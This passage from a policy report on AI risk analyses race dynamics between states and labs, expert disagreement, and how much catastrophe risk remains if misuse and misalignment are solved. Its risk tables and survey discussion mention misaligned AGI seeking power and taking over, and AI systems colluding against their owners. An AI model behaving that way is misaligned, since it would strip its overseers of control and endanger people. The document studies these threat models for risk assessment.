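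| | Who has to agree | How fast the harm comes | How visible it is | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A few governments | Hours | Obvious to everyone | Low, since nobody has to attack |
| Ozone loss | Governments and a few manufacturers | Decades | Measurable early | Low, since substitutes were fairly cheap |
| Climate change | Nearly every country and industry | Decades | Measurable, but spread out | High |
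| AI race | A few states and companies | Days to decades, depending on the scenario | Disputed, perhaps until late | High for whoever fears losing |

Shulman has the stronger case on the number of actors, since a slowdown in AI would need far fewer signatures than a climate treaty. His critics have the stronger case on the risks of restraint, because a country that holds back may expect its rival to dominate it, and there is no cheap substitute for being ahead.

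The nuclear case is also less reassuring than it looks. The superpowers avoided nuclear war but kept building weapons, and in the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads. Their leaders could see that a war would kill them but that one more warhead probably would not. The precedent is encouraging if the dangerous moment in AI is the decision to use a system against a rival. If the danger instead builds up through thousands of decisions to develop and deploy systems, the better comparison is the arms race, which went on for decades and slowed only when the two sides could count each other's missiles.

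Gradual disempowerment looks most like climate change in speed and visibility. Leaders would have less to fear from it than from a nuclear war. Davidson thinks that, at worst, a ruler could sit out the contest in a bunker and then control whatever their AI had won. Waste heat from a machine economy is more like ozone depletion, although restraint would cost more.

### Warnings that people already have

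Governments and developers have already heard grave warnings about AI, some from developers themselves. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, but the company still says it can't commit alone to the safeguards it recommends to everyone. In November 2026, Reuters quoted President Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed...*).

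Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. This shows that a government can quickly get a few leading rivals to agree on some precautions, much as Shulman expected. But a company can hire an auditor and keep racing, and all six companies are American, so the accord does nothing to reassure them about China.

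Leaders who ignore today's warnings might still heed better ones. Experts now disagree about the odds of catastrophe, and many of their warnings concern misaligned AI, which the adviser argument assumes away. A system that had made accurate forecasts for years might be much harder to dismiss.

Leaders would still have to know that they could trust an honest AI adviser. Davidson points out that people may doubt an AI's alignment even when it is aligned. Another participant in the debate with Greenblatt thought that proving alignment would remain extremely resource-intensive, so whoever skipped the proof would get ahead. A leader might also have an adviser that is honest but answers to someone else. One of Greenblatt's critics imagined asking such an AI about disempowerment. It politely confirms the problem, explains that it can't help change the government because government-aligned systems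 are overseeing it, and offers mental health advice.

### People who resist

Workers who lose their jobs will notice without an adviser telling them. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline leave out what such people would do. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the reactions that would speed the process up but neglect those that would slow it down.

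Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks AI's opponents may organise better than the Luddites did, because many will be highly skilled professionals. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union might absorb the shock more easily because it protects workers better, and China's government could control both the technology and what people say about it.

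This objection works well against stories in which people drift quietly into disaster, but it gives less reason to expect that they would prevent it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the old machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the Luddites did not have to persuade a rival country to give up its looms. If protesters stopped AI in one country, its government would still fear falling behind and might suppress the protests. A movement that spread across the leading countries at once would have a much better chance, but it would be harder to organise in China than in Europe.

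Resistance could also make the transition more violent. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. He calls the result a social singularity, a sudden upheaval caused by people's expectations of powerful AI, which could happen before such AI exists. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

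With honest advisers, the belief would be correct, but acting on it could still cause a disaster. In the example of the two prizes, state A attacks because it correctly expects B to be stronger in ten years. An adviser that made A more certain of this would make the attack more likely, unless it could also help B make a promise A could rely on.

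## How much risk would remain if misuse and misalignment were solved?

Honest advisers might not prevent every disaster, but the remaining ones could still be very unlikely. There is no single answer to how much of the danger from AI comes from racing, because many disasters would need both a race and a misused or misaligned system, and removing either one would prevent them.

### Why racing has no fixed share of the risk

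The numbers in this table are invented. They show the chance of a catastrophe in four possible worlds.

| | Racing continues | Racing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and misalignment unsolved | 20% | 6% |
| Misuse and misalignment solved | 4% | 1% |

Of the 20 points of risk in the top left, solving misuse and misalignment removes 16, ending the race removes 14, and doing both removes 19. If neither remedy causes disasters of its own, 11 of the 20 points come from disasters that need both the race and misuse or misalignment, 5 from disasters that need misuse or misalignment but no race, 3 from disasters that need only the race, and 1 from disasters that need neither. The separate reductions add up to 30 because both include the 11 points, which either remedy would remove.

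Racing therefore accounts for 14 of the 20 points if it ends first, but only 3 if it ends last. Game theorists sometimes average over the possible orders to get the Shapley value, which here would be 8.5 points for racing. That may be a fair way to divide blame, but it doesn't predict the effect of any intervention.

The 3 points are the relevant figure for whether racing is dangerous without misuse or misalignment. They are a small part of the original risk but three-quarters of what remains after solving those two problems. They may still overstate the danger from competition alone, because a hurried developer could release an aligned system that makes a mistake.

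The bottom-left world, where racing continues but researchers have solved everything else, may also be hard to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Someone who thinks competition alone is almost harmless could still have a strong reason to end the race today, because doing so would remove 14 points of risk.

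### Guesses by people in the debate

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance of a race between cultures that ends in extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single system. Both estimates had fallen significantly in about three years. He credited the drop to more open discussion of bad outcomes among computer scientists and to government pressure on the industry.

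These figures compare disasters with many actors to disasters with one, and neither assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Shulman noticed this, and said that if a robot rebellion involving software from several companies or countries counted towards the 10 percent, he too thought it a substantial possibility. For example, a developer could release a rogue system that beats its rivals because nobody spent time or money aligning it. That disaster would count towards the 11 points in the example.

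Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". He meant alignment good enough that AI with human-level abilities tries to help its user and doesn't lie to them or murder them. In the invented example, solving misuse and misalignment removes 80 percent of the risk, which fits his view if a supermajority is at least two-thirds. He also called competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so he could accept that ending the race would remove most of the risk too. His dispute with Critch was largely about what technical researchers should work on, and it is compatible with racing alone posing a few percentage points of risk.

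Critch later became much more pessimistic. In his 2024 post *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave a 35 percent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and go extinct as a result. He gave a separate 50 percent chance that people would keep control at first, then gradually cede the Earth to AGI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. In total, he estimated an 85 percent chance that everyone would be dead by 2050.

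Taken at face value, the second figure gives by far the largest estimate of the risk that would remain after people had avoided an early loss of control. They avoid it in 65 percent of cases, and in 50 of those 65 they die anyway, a risk of 77 percent. If researchers prevented every early loss of control, and the worlds they saved then faced the same risk as the others, the total risk would fall only from 85 to 77 percent. Adding up separate risks generally has this problem, because people who survive one danger are then exposed to the next.

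But the 50 percent estimate doesn't assume that later AI systems are aligned, or that nobody means harm. Critch attributes the risk to successionism, and predicts in the same post that between 1 and 10 percent of people will "gradually and willfully tolerate" the outcome. One commenter also doubted that the two dangers could be so separate, because technology advanced enough for industry to do without people would probably let someone kill everybody much faster, on purpose or by accident.

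In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson addresses the narrower question of how likely all humans are to lose control even if researchers solve alignment. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a relative estimate, so someone who gave those more familiar dangers a 20 percent chance would give this one about 2 percent.

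It's also unclear how much the ratio already accounts for the chance that researchers never solve alignment. If the 2 percent included that uncertainty and they had a 50 percent chance of solving it, the risk in a world where they succeeded would be 4 percent. Davidson called his notes very rough and spent only a couple of days on them.

His guess also leaves out some disasters that could count as caused by competition alone. It doesn't cover a war between states that both keep control of their AI. If competition strips most people of influence and leaves a few owners in charge of the economy, he counts that as power concentration, on the other side of his ratio. The total risk from competition alone could therefore be higher than he guesses, depending on how likely these outcomes are and whether they are bad enough to count.

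All these guesses depend on what "solved" means. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI stays somewhat misaligned, but he doubts that this middle state would last, because millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment for years. They would probably either make progress that sped up further progress or be too misaligned to make much. In his post on Windows on Theory, Barak likewise thinks misalignment is unlikely to stay level as AI helps to build its successors. If they're right, the table's two rows cover most of the possibilities. Otherwise, it needs a row in between for cases like Critch's automated companies, which drift a little further from their boards each year.

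Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" of causes, but his guess doesn't include a probability that things go badly. The causes he lists include safety incidents, disinformation, inequality and poor international cooperation, so the list doesn't isolate the effect of competition. His guess does suggest that a large part of the risk is like the 11 points in the example, where removing any one of several causes might be enough to prevent the bad outcome.

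Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, was 70 to 80 percent. The figure covers every route to that outcome, including misaligned AI as well as gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't show how much danger he thinks would remain after solving alignment.

### Surveys of experts

The most detailed recent survey has a category for racing, but the category's definition includes faulty systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and if they took pragmatic,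 cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to "release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the 16.6 percent includes at least some disasters that a working system would prevent. The 7 percent doesn't isolate competition either, because pragmatic precautions fall well short of solving misuse and misalignment, and some of them might slow the race itself. Racing also contributes to the risks in other rows, since experts mentioned race pressures as a reason for the most severe risks in general.

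The percentages aren't shares of a single total. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10 percent chance without new precautions, which would already add up to 180 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate the chance that at least one would occur. They also use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than this report does, counting either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if no one dies.

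Another category in the study comes closer to disasters without a bad actor or a faulty machine. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "multi-agent risks" as risks from incentives or the structure of a system when several AIs interact, including conflict, collusion and cascading failures. Even with precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from these risks was at least 5 percent, as it was for every other risk in the study. But the category would also include AI systems colluding against their owners, which is misalignment, so it too is a mixture.

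A second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, uses a higher threshold than 100 million deaths and doesn't separate the causes. Its forecasts, made in May and June 2026, are for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly and 2 percent if it progresses slowly.

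The 8-point gap is more like the example's 14 points in kind than its 3. Ending the race would probably slow AI down, and forecasters said that fast progress is dangerous partly because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the gap includes risk from misuse and misalignment, and progress could be fast without any rivalry. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated that, with rapid progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI. Forecasters who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. The share of risk due to racing is hard to isolate for the same reason.

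*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an older paper, did ask researchers to divide the probability among five scenarios. Of the 135 people invited, 75 replied, and they disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely. Most were also very unsure of their own answers. Even with more agreement, someone who expects a race to produce a misaligned system would have to decide which scenario to count that risk under. A survey could avoid this problem by asking each expert for all four numbers in the first table, but none of these surveys did.

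### Whether the risks stand or fall together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't need precise estimates for their case against racing. They argue that their five risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. The table gives a rough summary of what each risk depends on.

| Risk | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | AGI has goals that conflict with human values and seeks power to pursue them |
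| Malevolent use of aligned AGI | Control of AGI allows world domination, and someone malevolent gains it |
| Preventive war | A state believes its rival's AGI would allow domination, and the rival can't credibly promise restraint |
| Chain of disruptions | Shocks from AI weaken societies faster than they can recover |
| Gradual transfer of power | Competition and failed coordination lead people to keep handing power to obedient AI |

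Becoming convinced that AGI would never seek power should barely change someone's estimate of the chance that a frightened government would attack a rival's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catastrophic misuse might even become more likely if takeover by misaligned AGI turned out to be unrealistic, presumably because obedient AI would be more useful to a tyrant. They accept that all five risks assume large advances in AI, but people who want to race already expect those advances.

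The argument works well against someone who thinks alignment research will take care of everything. It is weaker for the last three risks, the ones that matter once misuse and misalignment are solved. Preventive war and the gradual transfer of power both happen only if rivals fail to reach a deal, and a chain of disruptions would be easier to stop if governments cooperated. If Shulman is right that a few well-advised governments could agree to slow down, that is a reason to lower all three estimates. For example, suppose each of the three has a 1 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 3 percent. If they always occur together, in worlds where diplomacy has failed, it is 1 percent.

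How long the risk lasts matters at least as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a safe first AGI would not end these dangers, because later systems, institutions and leaders could bring them back. A risk from competition of 0.1 percent a year would add up to about 7 percent by 2100, compared with about 0.5 percent over the five years that the Delphi experts considered.
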